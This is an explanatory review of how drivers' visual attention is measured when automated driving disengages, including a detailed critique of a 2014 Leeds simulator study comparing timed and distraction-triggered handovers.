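# Predictable and Unpredictable Disengagement of Automated Driving and Drivers' Visual Attention

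## When is a handover from automation predictable?

Automated driving systems take over steering, braking and acceleration on some roads and at some speeds, then return control to the driver. Researchers have studied this handover closely since about 2010, mostly in driving simulators. They ask, among other things, whether drivers cope worse when the handover surprises them, and in particular whether their gaze becomes less steady. The evidence that gaze becomes less steady comes largely from one 2014 simulator experiment, and how to interpret it depends heavily on what counted as a surprise in that experiment.

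A car is driving itself along a motorway, following a route in its navigation system. Two kilometres before the exit, the dashboard shows a message that automated driving will end there. The driver puts down a phone, checks the traffic and takes the wheel. Another car with the same system reaches a newly resurfaced stretch that has no lane markings yet. Its cameras can no longer detect the lane, a chime sounds, and the driver has a few seconds to start steering.

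*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which carmakers win approval for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, distinguishes planned from unplanned events. A "planned event" is "known in advance", such as a motorway exit, while an "unplanned event" is unknown in advance but very likely to happen sooner or later, such as missing lane markings, road works, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The distinction depends on the information in the car's software, and the driver may know more or less than that. A motorway exit can startle a driver absorbed in a film, even if it has been in the navigation system since the trip began. A driver who spots orange cones half a kilometre ahead may have both hands on the wheel before the car sounds an alert.

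### Levels, limits and requests

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout and step in whenever necessary. At Level 3 the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, a signal from the car to resume control. (Level 1 automates only steering or only speed. At Level 4 the car no longer depends on a person to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions it can handle.)

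Those conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and circumstances in which the automation is designed to work. For systems under Regulation 157, the domain includes only roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) lists poor weather, road works, tunnels, merges and night-time as conditions outside the domain, each of which triggers a takeover request. A Level 3 driver therefore can't count on reading for an hour without interruption.

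The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the driver must be in control, such as the start of a lane closure. Disengagement is the moment when the automation stops steering, controlling speed, or both. It happens during the handover, which runs from the first notice to stable manual driving. The handover starts two kilometres before the announced exit, but on the unmarked road the request and disengagement may be only seconds apart.

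Drivers also differ in how engaged they are when a handover begins. A driver who has stopped controlling the car, stopped following the traffic, or both is out of the loop. At Level 2, a driver with hands in lap and eyes on the road has given up control but still knows where the other cars are. At Level 3, a driver busy with a task such as reading or playing a game may have lost track of the traffic as well.

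Some disengagements are silent failures, in which the automation stops working properly without a takeover request or any other warning. The cause may be a system limit, a situation that the makers know the car cannot handle. The driver can often see such a situation too, for example when lane lines are faded or the road bends sharply. The cause may also be a malfunction, a fault that the designers did not foresee and that gives the driver no cue on the road.

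### Four kinds of foresight, and the driver's eyes

A disengagement is predictable if the driver can foresee it from its timing, an announcement or visible cues on the road. One of these can be present without the others. If a system switches off every ten minutes, a driver can learn the interval after a few disengagements and know when to expect the next one, even though nothing on the road signals it.

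A driver may also know why a handover is coming but not exactly when. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, lists a 2014 experiment by Dogan and colleagues with a traffic jam assistant. The assistant switched off either when the jam had cleared and the car passed 50 km/h, or while traffic was still dense. In the first case, a driver who sees the jam clearing can guess that the assistant will soon switch off, but not the exact second.

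Predictability is also separate from how much notice the driver gets. In the experiments in Lu's survey that reported a figure, drivers had between 1.5 and 7 seconds before a collision. Seven seconds gives a driver much more time to react, but the request to take over may still be unexpected. A driver who sees an unmarked stretch of road ahead may need no notice at all.

Predictability also depends on who starts the change, because a driver who decides to take over chooses the moment. *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) distinguishes active from passive transitions on this basis. In active transitions, whoever initiates the change also ends up in control and is usually prepared for it. In passive transitions, control passes to a party that did not ask for it, and the lack of preparation may make the transition unsafe. This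 distinction works well for a driver who switches the automation off to overtake, but badly for one who notices in mid-bend that the car has stopped steering. The second driver also initiates the takeover, but only because the automation has already failed.

Where a driver is looking is separate from whether a handover is predictable. A driver may know that the exit is a minute away and keep reading, while another may be watching the road and still be surprised by a malfunction. Gaze matters because it determines which cues the driver can pick up. It also complicates studies of what happens after the handover, because the outcome they measure is gaze too. A driver who was looking at a phone when the automation stopped begins the measurement with their eyes in a different place from a driver who was watching the road.

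Some systems are designed so that unexpected disengagements happen when drivers seem inattentive. Lu notes that traffic jam assistants may disengage when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for about 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. A hands-off timer is a crude test of attention, since the driver may be watching the road the whole time. A cut-out based on gaze is stricter because it disengages the automation only when the driver has looked away. Natasha Merat and colleagues included such a cut-out in their 2014 simulator experiment with Level 3 automation, the source of the claim about unsteady gaze. According to Lu, the automation disengaged either on a timer or based on where the driver had been looking. The two conditions therefore differ both in whether the disengagement was expected and in whether the driver was attentive.

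### The Delft classification

Lu's thesis reprints a classification of control transitions that Lu and four co-authors published in 2016. It sorts transitions by whether a rule or limit requires them or they are optional, whether the driver or the automation initiates them, and who is in control afterwards. These criteria give eight combinations, but the classification leaves out the two in which the automation initiates an optional transition, so it has six types. Current automation doesn't initiate optional transitions because it follows decision rules that its makers have written into the software and has no preferences.

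Three of the six types put the driver in control. In the first, the driver chooses to take over, for example by switching off cruise control on a quiet road (optional, driver-initiated). In the second, the driver has to step in after discovering a failure that came without warning (mandatory, driver-initiated). In the third, the automation initiates the change because it has exceeded its limits, on-board diagnostics have found a fault, or the hands-off timer has run out. The other three types put the car in control, as when it brakes for a driver who has failed to react.

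The 2016 version added the question of whether a transition is required. This separates the driver who overtakes from the driver who rescues the car in mid-bend, whom the 2015 version, with only four types, grouped together. The scheme is still too coarse for studying predictability. It puts an announced motorway exit, vanished lane markings, a timer and a cut-out for inattention in the same type, because in each case the automation initiates a mandatory transition and leaves the driver in control. The scheme was designed to describe who does what, not what the driver expects.

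Lu also classifies only transitions that ended successfully, and does not count a moment when neither the driver nor the automation is in control as a driving state. A silent failure creates such a moment, which lasts from the disengagement until the driver notices.

Lu's framework includes attention by treating monitoring as a task in its own right, next to steering and speed control. It represents monitoring by a value, alpha, that runs from 0 (the driver takes in nothing, as when asleep) to 1 (the driver is fully aware of the situation). When the automation does all the steering and speed control, the car and driver are in State 3 if alpha is 1, State 4 if it is between 0 and 1, and State 5 if it is 0. The same car on the same road can be in any of these states, because they describe what the driver is doing, whereas the SAE levels set out what the driver should be doing. A driver can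 also move between states without touching the wheel, for example by looking up from a book.

The table describes six common disengagements by the four factors and the driver's gaze. The entries are typical cases, and individual cars differ. In every row, the driver is in control afterwards.

| Disengagement | Does the driver know when? | Visible cause | Notice | Who initiates it, and is it mandatory? | Gaze at that moment |
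|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed ending | Yes, after learning the interval | None | Often none | Car; mandatory | Anywhere |
| Announced exit | Yes | Road signs, route map | Long, up to minutes | Car; mandatory | Anywhere, with time to return to the road |
| Distraction-triggered cut-out | No | None on the road | Short or none | Car; mandatory | Away from the road |
| System limit | Roughly, if the cause is in view | Often | Seconds, or none if silent | Car, or driver if silent; mandatory | Anywhere |
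| Malfunction | No | None | Seconds if the car detects the fault, otherwise none | Car, or driver if silent; mandatory | Anywhere |
| Driver-initiated takeover | Yes | Whatever prompted the driver | Not needed | Driver; optional | Usually on the road |

Only the distraction-triggered cut-out depends on where the driver is looking. With a timed ending or a malfunction, an experimenter can give half the participants a game to play, have the other half watch the road, and compare how surprise affects each group. Doing the same for the cut-out would require triggering it on attentive drivers too, and it would then no longer be a response to distraction.

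### Level 3 on the market in 2026

Regulations now allow Level 3 driving in more situations, but fewer Level 3 cars are on offer. Regulation 157 entered into force in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raise the cap to 130 km/h, but, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out, only for systems that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, the procedure the system carries out if the driver does not respond. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). China is also drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated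 driving systems* (2026).

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. It later obtained approval for 95 km/h in Germany, while the American version stayed at 40 mph (64 km/h) and worked only in California and Nevada. WardsAuto reported that the company had dropped the system from the facelifted 2026 S-Class in favour of an advanced Level 2 system, though it still planned a Level 3 successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). By November 2026 that plan looked doubtful. *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, had told journalists that early Level 3 had been of limited practical use and that Mercedes would skip to Level 4, with production cars only after 2030.

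BMW does not offer its Level 3 assistant on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 23 November 2026). Stellantis shelved its Level 3 project before selling any cars with it because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (快科技, 2026).

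The Level 2 systems that replace Level 3 systems work on far more roads, including city streets, and require drivers to watch the road the whole time. Carmakers therefore have less reason to allow time for a driver who has looked away to take over. Drivers of these cars will probably get fewer announced handovers than they would have with Level 3, and more disengagements triggered by their own inattention.

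## How is gaze measured, and what counts as erratic?

A car that switches off its automation when the driver looks away needs a definition of looking away, and so do researchers who measure gaze afterwards. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), the Level 3 simulator experiment behind the claim about unsteady gaze, used two definitions. The automation disengaged when drivers looked outside an ellipse around the road ahead for ten seconds, and the researchers used a smaller circle to measure where drivers looked once they were driving again. Other researchers draw the area differently, or classify video by eye instead of using angles, so measures with the same name often don't measure quite the same thing.

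### From eye position to fixations and glances

Eye trackers film the eyes with cameras mounted on the dashboard or on a pair of glasses, and software estimates the direction of gaze many times a second. Neither arrangement works for everyone. Stokanović, Sodnik and Miljković (2025), in *From Raw Gaze to Meaningful Features*, recorded 28 people in a simulator with glasses that took 100 samples a second, and had to drop four because of missing data. Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher, in *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, fitted cameras to a car that seven people drove on ordinary roads for about a month each. They excluded people who wore glasses or had a beard, and ruled out heavy mascara.

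The eyes rest on one spot for a few tenths of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). Most analyses first separate the two by speed. Ahlstrom and colleagues counted gaze as a fixation if it moved slower than 125 degrees a second for more than a tenth of a second. Stokanović and colleagues adapted the cut-off to each recording. They took the average speed of all samples below a starting value, added a multiple of the standard deviation to get a new cut-off, and repeated this until the cut-off settled. Different rules give different fixations for the same recording, which makes results harder to reproduce, according to the review *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*.

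Video coding avoids the problem but takes a lot of labour. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, filmed 30 Volvo employees on public roads in a test car that seemed to drive itself, while a person in the back seat steered it with hidden controls. The researchers roughly equate the simulated system with Level 4, although it issued takeover requests. For ten frames per second, they recorded which of eight areas the driver was looking at, such as the road, a mirror, the instruments or a phone, or marked the frame as unknown. The segments they kept total about 97,000 frames. Video shows which area a driver is looking at but not the exact angle, so it can't give a spread in degrees. Coding it also relies on human judgement. The international standard on drivers' visual behaviour (ISO, 2020) includes a check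 of 5% of the data before analysis and a method for calculating Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

Researchers can measure glances with either method. A glance is an unbroken stretch of looking at one area, and it may contain several fixations. A driver who reads the speed and then the fuel gauge makes two fixations but only one glance at the instruments.

### Percent road centre

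Percent road centre is the share of gaze that falls on the road ahead. Ahlstrom and colleagues give the original definition of the road ahead as a circle with a radius of 8° around the direction in which the driver looks most often. Two simulator studies used a rectangle instead. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) studied Level 3 handovers, and *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (Halin, Deliège and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 drivers who could switch adaptive cruise control (Level 1) on and off as they liked.

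| Study | What the researchers counted | Road area | Period behind each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom and colleagues | Fixations, then all gaze samples | Circle of 8° radius around the most frequent gaze direction | 4 s |
| Merat and colleagues | Gaze samples within fixations | 6° circle around the most frequent fixation point | 5 s, or the whole manual stretch |
| Pampel and colleagues | Fixations | 20° by 15° around the mean fixation point | 20 s (10 s either side) |
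| Halin and colleagues | All gaze samples | 20° by 15° around the most frequent gaze direction | About 5 min in the main analysis |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Video frames with a known gaze direction | Forward road, as judged by a coder | 6 to 30 s |

The rectangle covers 300 square degrees. Merat and colleagues used "a 6° circular region", which covers 113 square degrees if 6° is the radius and 28 if it is the diameter; they don't specify which. The ellipse for their disengagement trigger, with radii of 10° and 6°, covers 188. A driver who looked 8° off centre along the ellipse's long axis could therefore keep the automation running indefinitely and still score zero on percent road centre.

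The position of the area matters too. In manual driving, the most frequent gaze direction is a good guess at where the road is, but a Level 3 driver may spend longer looking at a tablet than at the road. If a driver divides their gaze between the two, the mean fixation point lies between them, where the driver seldom looks. The area can also include glances at mirrors. For one of the seven drivers in Ahlstrom and colleagues' study, nearly 10% of the gaze samples inside the road circle were looks at the rear-view mirror.

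Long windows obscure changes at the handover. Pampel and colleagues' window extends ten seconds either side, so their value for the moment of disengagement averages equal periods of automated and manual driving, and largely smooths out swings much shorter than 20 seconds.

Ahlstrom and colleagues got an average of 36% from fixations and 44% from all gaze samples, even though they used the same area and the same recordings for both. The two series had a correlation of 0.95. Comparing a level of 70% in one study with 60% in another is therefore risky, but comparing how the values change over time is safer.

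An average can hide those changes. Suppose one driver scores 70, 70, 70 and 70% in four successive time slots, and another scores 50, 90, 60 and 80%. Both average 70%, but the second driver's score changes by an average of 30 percentage points from one slot to the next. The usual measure of variation, the standard deviation, is 0 for the first driver and about 16 points for the second. However, it does not depend on the order of the scores. A driver who scores 50, 60, 80 and 90% has the same average and standard deviation as the second driver, but is steadily returning their attention to the road.

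Published curves are also usually averages over a group of drivers. If drivers' gaze swings at different moments, the swings cancel out and the curve looks flat. If every driver checks the mirrors eight seconds after the disengagement, the curve dips even though each driver's behavior is normal. Merat and colleagues' evidence of unsteady gaze comes from such a group curve.

### The length of glances and the spread of gaze

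Percent road centre gives the same score to many short looks away as to one long one. Two drivers who each look away for 12 seconds in a minute both score 80%, even if one takes six glances of two seconds and the other a single glance of 12. Off-road glance duration, the length of each look away from the road, separates them. Pipkorn and colleagues reported the share of glances longer than two seconds, because research on manual driving has linked such glances to a higher risk of crashing. When a glance began before their 30-second window or ended after it, they measured its full length. Cutting glances off at the edge would have shortened the longest ones most, and one driver looked away for about five minutes. They classed looks at the mirrors and instruments as off-road, so a safety check counts the same as a look at a phone.

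Gaze dispersion is usually the standard deviation of gaze position in degrees, calculated separately for the horizontal and vertical directions. Stokanović and colleagues combine the two into the area of an ellipse that should hold about 95% of gaze points:

A = 6π · σₕ · σᵥ · √(1 − ρ²)

Here σₕ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of horizontal and vertical gaze position, and ρ is the correlation between the two positions. With standard deviations of 8° and 6° and no correlation, the area is about 905 square degrees.

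Standard deviation is based on squared distances from the mean, so one look 40° to the side adds roughly as much variance as 16 equally long looks 10° to the side. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study of manual driving, also reports the share of gaze in the densest 5% of 2° bins, which a few distant looks affect much less.

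### Transitions and entropy

None of these measures records the order of glances. A glance-transition matrix does. Each row stands for an area that the driver's gaze leaves, each column for the area it moves to, and each cell gives the share of departures that take that route. For a driver who keeps repeating the cycle road, mirror, road, speedometer, the matrix looks like this:

| From | To road | To mirror | To speedometer |
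|---|---|---|---|
| Road | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mirror | 1 | – | 0 |
| Speedometer | 1 | 0 | – |

In *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios*, the main pattern in every condition was to look ahead, look elsewhere and look ahead again. Gaze transitions between areas can also show whether a car is driving itself. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* identified 32 informative transitions, 14 related to manual driving and 18 to automated driving.

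Entropy reduces such information to a single number. Spatial entropy, which many papers call stationary gaze entropy, measures how evenly gaze is spread over areas:

Hₛ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaze in area i. If a driver gives 0.7 of their gaze to the road, 0.2 to the mirrors and 0.1 to the instruments, the three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to 1.16 bits. The maximum for three areas is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when each gets a third of the gaze. Dividing by this maximum gives a normalised value of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

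Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where gaze will go next:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is a cell of the matrix, and πᵢ is the share of all departures that start from area i. A driver who strictly alternates between road and mirror, giving each the same time, has a spatial entropy of 1 bit, and a transition entropy of 0 because the next area is always certain. The driver in the matrix has a transition entropy of 0.5 bits, because half the departures are from the road, each with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the other half have only one possible destination. That driver's cycle is completely regular, but the value is above 0 because the formula uses only the area the driver is leaving, not the ones before it.

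Researchers also disagree about whether gaze that stays in the same area counts as a transition. In *Automated-Truck Penetration* it does not. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers by 41 drivers in a set-up that links a vehicle to a simulated road. Their paper, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, divides the view into a 3 by 3 grid and uses a formula that lets gaze remain in the same cell. With this formula, the strictly alternating driver no longer scores zero, and the score depends on how often the driver switches as well as how predictably. At 100 samples a second, two-second glances give about 0.05 bits and half-second glances about 0.14.

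Transition entropy is poorly suited to the first seconds after a disengagement because it needs a lot of data. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues (2018) tested nine people driving manually on a closed track. When rested, the drivers made about 77 fixations a minute, or about six in five seconds, which is too few to estimate the probabilities of the 72 possible moves between different cells of a 3 by 3 grid. Finer grids leave rows and columns of the transition matrix empty, which makes the estimates unstable, according to *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving*.

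### Three meanings of "erratic"

"Erratic" gaze has no standard definition. Merat and colleagues described gaze patterns as "variable" or "stable" based on changes in percent road centre from one five-second slot to the next. "Erratic" can also mean that gaze is widely spread, which dispersion and spatial entropy measure, or that it switches often between areas, which researchers count in switches per minute. *Measuring inter- and intra-individual differences in visual scan patterns* uses "erratic" for transitions with high entropy, meaning that the switches are unpredictable.

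These meanings can conflict. One driver might look at the road for 30 seconds and then at a tablet for 30 seconds, while another alternates between the two every second for a minute. Both would have a percent road centre of 50%, the same dispersion and a spatial entropy of 1 bit. If percent road centre is calculated in ten-second slots, the first driver scores 100% in the first three slots and 0% in the last three, while the second scores 50% in every slot, despite switching 59 times to the first driver's one.

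Gaze measures also conflict in real drivers. Shiferaw and colleagues found that rested drivers' gaze narrowed slightly over a two-hour drive, while their gaze transitions became less predictable. *Acute methamphetamine and alcohol usage alters gaze behaviour during driving* reports a placebo-controlled trial in which methamphetamine lowered spatial entropy and raised transition entropy. Halin and colleagues had drivers do mental arithmetic. In light traffic, the horizontal spread of gaze was 6.6° during the arithmetic and 8.1° between bouts, while percent road centre barely changed. Over whole drives, however, the arithmetic was associated with a lower percent road centre and a wider vertical spread, because drivers looked around more in the pauses. Mental arithmetic therefore appears to scatter gaze if the analysis covers whole drives, but to concentrate it if the pauses are excluded.

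### Why neither high nor low values are good in themselves

Stokanović and colleagues interpret a small gaze ellipse as a sign of stable fixation and higher attention. This is hard to reconcile with Halin and colleagues' finding that drivers' gaze was most concentrated when they were doing mental arithmetic. *On-to-off-path gaze shift cancellations lead to gaze concentration* (2020), a simulator study, traced this kind of concentration to mentally loaded drivers cancelling glances away from the road. A driver with a percent road centre of 100% in the first ten seconds after a disengagement has not looked at a mirror. A steady percent road centre is not a reliable sign of attention either, since a driver who never looks up from a phone has a constant 0%.

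Wide or unpredictable gaze is just as ambiguous. Shiferaw and colleagues found that a night without sleep raised both entropies, but they also cite earlier research that links higher entropy to exploring a scene, which drivers have to do just after taking over. Sun and colleagues treat both extremes as abnormal, with very high entropy indicating disorganised search and very low entropy indicating tunnel vision. They set the cut-offs at the lowest 10% and highest 25% of each driver's own values in a session, so about 35% of frames count as abnormal on each measure, however well the person drove.

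Gaze direction alone doesn't show what a driver took in or why they looked. In *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) note that drivers take in a good deal through peripheral vision and sometimes look straight at something without noticing it. A tracker that defines the road as straight ahead can also be wrong on a left-hand bend, where it records the driver's necessary look to the left as a look away. Ahlström and colleagues propose judging glances by their purpose, starting from what the driver needs to check in a given situation. This requires manual coding and knowledge of the traffic rules and the driver's intended route, and there is still no simple way to tell when a driver has looked enough.

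Comparing drivers with themselves is more practical. Pipkorn and colleagues also filmed their participants driving manually on the same stretches of road, which gives a better standard than any fixed percentage. This manual baseline is probably too lenient for the first seconds after a disengagement, because a driver who has just put down a book has more to check than one who was already driving.

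## What happened when disengagement was timed or triggered by distraction?

Merat and colleagues had no such manual baseline and instead compared the same drivers after the timed and the distraction-triggered disengagements. They wanted to find out whether a car that tracks its driver's eyes could reserve automation for attentive drivers, whether this worked better than a fixed schedule, and how quickly people got back to driving. Predictability was not among their stated aims, and they brought in expectation afterwards to explain the results.

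### Three drives on the same motorway

The drivers sat in a Jaguar S-type in the University of Leeds simulator, inside a dome four metres across with a 250° view of the road. They were aged 28 to 67, had more than ten years' driving experience and drove an average of 27,207 miles (about 44,000 km) a year. All of them had taken part in two earlier Leeds studies of automation, so they were already familiar with the simulator and the system.

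Each person drove 88 km of three-lane motorway three times, and the order of the drives varied between people. The automation came on about 2 km into each drive. It was set to 70 mph (113 km/h), kept 1.5 seconds behind any car in front and steered along the middle lane. In the Baseline drive it stayed on until the last 5.8 km, where an incident such as road works narrowed the motorway to one lane and the driver had to take over.

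The other two drives ended the same way, but the automation was interrupted earlier in each. In the Fixed drive, it switched off after six minutes and came back on after a minute of manual driving, as long as the car was near the middle of the lane. At 70 mph, about six of these handovers happened before the lane closure. In the Variable drive, the automation switched off only when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds, and it also came back on after a minute. No driver could have more than nine cut-outs.

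A small panel below the speedometer showed "ACC/LKS" (adaptive cruise control and lane keeping system) while the automation was on. Merat and colleagues describe no other signal, such as a sound, a message or a countdown. Pipkorn and colleagues call the cut-outs takeover requests in their summary of the experiment, but the published method describes no request. The automation switched off with no system fault and no obstacle ahead, so the experiment did not test how drivers respond to a failure. Drivers would, however, find it hard to tell an unannounced switch-off from a silent failure.

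The Level 3 label does not fit the Variable drive well, because the automation disengaged when drivers looked away. Drivers therefore had to provide something closer to the constant supervision of Level 2.

### Where drivers looked in the first minute

Over the first manual minute, mean percent road centre was 73.1% in the Fixed drive and 71.7% in the Variable drive. This 1.4-point difference was not significant (F = 0.24) and was much smaller than the standard deviations between drivers (13.7 and 11.0 points). Percent road centre may also be an insensitive measure. Louw and Merat (2017) preferred gaze dispersion in *Are you in the loop?*, a later Leeds simulator study, because earlier research had found percent road centre less sensitive when calculated from fixations, as it was in the 2014 study.

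Merat and colleagues (2014) then divided the minute into twelve five-second slots. After the timed disengagement, the average stayed fairly steady, and Pipkorn and colleagues read it off the published curve as about 70% for the first part of the minute. After the distraction-triggered disengagement, they read 58% at the start and 80% by 15 to 20 seconds. The average then fell until about 40 to 45 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that attention stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds after the distraction-triggered disengagements.

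The two curves had different shapes (interaction between drive and time, F(11,275) = 2.85, p = .001), but there was again no overall difference between the drives, because a low start and a high peak cancel out in the average. In the abstract, however, Merat and colleagues describe attention to the road after predictable disengagements as "higher and more stable". The averages don't support "higher", so the claim depends on stability.

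The interaction is weak evidence of instability, because it shows only that the curves differ. It could also have been significant if gaze after the cut-out had risen smoothly from 58% to 75% and stayed there, which would be a slow but steady recovery. The follow-up tests covered the rise from the first five seconds to the next five. For the first cut-out, t(26) = 2.05, almost exactly at the usual two-sided threshold of 2.056. For the second, t(15) = 2.20. Merat and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests, and they did not test the later fall that makes the pattern look erratic.

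The p-value of .001 is probably also too low. The test assumes that the difference between two slots varies across drivers by the same amount for every pair of slots. Neighbouring slots usually resemble each other more than distant ones, which breaks this assumption. The researchers found no significant violation, but with 26 drivers and 12 slots their check had little power to detect one. The most cautious correction would give a p-value of about .10. The correct value lies between .001 and .10, probably closer to .001.

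The cut-out also synchronised the drivers. Each had just spent ten seconds looking away, so they probably looked up at about the same time and may have checked their mirrors and speed at similar moments. Six minutes into the Fixed drive, people could have been looking anywhere, so the group curve could look steadier even if each driver's gaze varied just as much. Merat and colleagues did not report how much each driver's score changed from slot to slot.

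### Speed, lane position and steering

The table gives the averages for the first manual minute.

| Measure | Fixed | Variable | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 32.8 m/s (73 mph) | 31.4 m/s (70 mph) | Yes (p < .05) |
| Minimum speed | 29.5 m/s (66 mph) | 26.5 m/s (59 mph) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Steering reversals of 1° per minute | 32.7 | 36.4 | No |
| Standard deviation of lane position | 0.27 m | 0.51 m | No |
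| Percent road centre | 73.1 | 71.7 | No |

Only the speeds differed reliably. Minimum speed also varied far more between drivers after the cut-outs (standard deviation 6.4 m/s) than after the timed endings (1.8 m/s), so some people must have slowed down a lot. Merat and colleagues don't explain why. The car may have coasted while distracted drivers found the accelerator, which would be a sign of lost control, or the drivers may have slowed on purpose to give themselves time, which would be a sensible precaution.

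The standard deviation of lane position measures how much the car weaves. The Variable average is 0.51 m, nearly twice the Fixed one, but its own standard deviation is 1.24 m. Since weaving can't be negative, a few drivers must have had very large values, probably because they changed lanes. The slot-by-slot analysis also showed no significant difference between the drives, only a strong effect of time (F(11,209) = 17.88, p < .0001). Weaving looked somewhat greater after the cut-outs until about 35 seconds, but the difference could be due to chance. The abstract lists steadier lane position as a benefit of predictable disengagement, but the statistics don't support this.

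Steering corrections did differ clearly. Merat and colleagues compared the amount of steering activity at 0.3 to 0.6 Hz, which consists of small corrections repeated every two or three seconds, with all other steering. This ratio was higher after the timed disengagement (F(1,23) = 45.45, p < .0001), which they interpret as more strategic control of the car.

The result could also be read the other way. The researchers themselves note that the measure normally goes with a more demanding driving task, and the plain count of steering reversals was slightly higher after the cut-outs. The road may matter too. A driver going round a bend makes slow, wide movements of the wheel, which add to the "other" steering and lower the ratio. In the Fixed drive everyone got control back about 13 km from the start, while in the Variable drive the places were scattered along a motorway with gentle S-bends.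 If the Fixed stretch happened to be fairly straight, that alone would have raised the ratio.

### The 10-second lag and the 40-second recovery

In both drives, steering corrections were rare for the first ten seconds after the automation disengaged and then rose sharply, and weaving jumped between 10 and 15 seconds. Merat and colleagues infer that drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control. At 70 mph, a car covers 310 to 470 metres in that time. Drivers may have spent part of it noticing that the automation was off, since the only signal described is a panel that stopped showing a few letters. The figure therefore may not apply to cars that sound an alarm.

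Steering and lane position settled after about 35 to 40 seconds in both drives, so this result has no bearing on whether predictability helps. The researchers had no comparison with ordinary manual driving, so they could not tell whether drivers had returned to their normal standard or levelled off at a worse one. They still proposed about 40 seconds as a possible "comfortable transition time", which American policy on Level 3 required at the time but did not define.

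The figure became widely known, but the experiment behind it was sometimes misdescribed. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016), a literature review for a British driverless-car project, listed the figure as a key finding and described the comparison as one between planned handovers and responses to a critical event. Neither disengagement in the experiment involved a critical event. A reader of the review's summary would conclude that drivers take as long to settle after an emergency as after a planned handover, but the experiment did not test this.

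### How many drivers were there?

The reported sample sizes are inconsistent. Forty-six people completed the study, and Merat and colleagues excluded 12 for missing data, which leaves 34, but they analysed 37. The degrees of freedom for a repeated-measures test give the number of drivers in it, and they imply 26 drivers for the gaze curves, 24 for steering corrections and 20 for lane position. The speed comparison has 73 error degrees of freedom, which fits 75 separate drives, although 37 drivers could supply only 74. This figure also suggests that the analysis treated each person's two drives as if they came from different people. Doing so usually makes a test less sensitive, so the lack of a difference in the averages is less informative than it seems.

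The missing drivers are probably not a random group, because anyone who never looked away for ten seconds had no disengagement to analyse. The gaze curves compare the same 26 people in both drives, which is fair, but these people may have been the ones who looked away most readily. The results might not apply to drivers who tend to keep their eyes on the road.

### What the drivers could foresee

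The statistical comparison covered only the first handover in each drive. Merat and colleagues chose it because fewer and fewer drivers triggered later cut-outs, leaving too little data to compare. Drivers could not have learned the six-minute interval from a single handover, and the researchers do not mention telling them the schedule. The first timed disengagement may therefore have been as unexpected as the first cut-out.

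The drivers may also have already known the schedule. *The Effects of a Scheduled Driver Engagement Strategy in Automated Driving* (Blommer, Curry and colleagues, 2015) traces the pattern of six automated minutes and one manual minute to a 2012 paper by Oliver Carsten and colleagues. That paper came from the same Leeds project, and the drivers had already taken part in two of the project's studies. Whether the 2014 experiment compared an expected event with an unexpected one depends on what they remembered from those studies and what the staff told them in the 25-minute practice session.

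The Variable drive has the opposite problem. According to Merat and colleagues, around half the drivers had learned by the third cut-out to keep the automation on by facing the road, and only one driver had all nine cut-outs. The follow-up tests fit this pattern, since they included 27 drivers for the first cut-out and 16 for the second. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as drivers having less reason to look away later on. But if drivers did learn the rule, they could predict these cut-outs better than timed ones, because their own behavior determined whether the automation cut out.

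*Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, a simulator study of Level 2 driving by He, DeGuzman and Donmez, describes the 2014 experiment as comparing a regular schedule with one that was "variable and thus unpredictable". The "thus" is a mistake, because a driver can easily foresee a disengagement that comes at irregular times if the driver's own behaviour triggers it.

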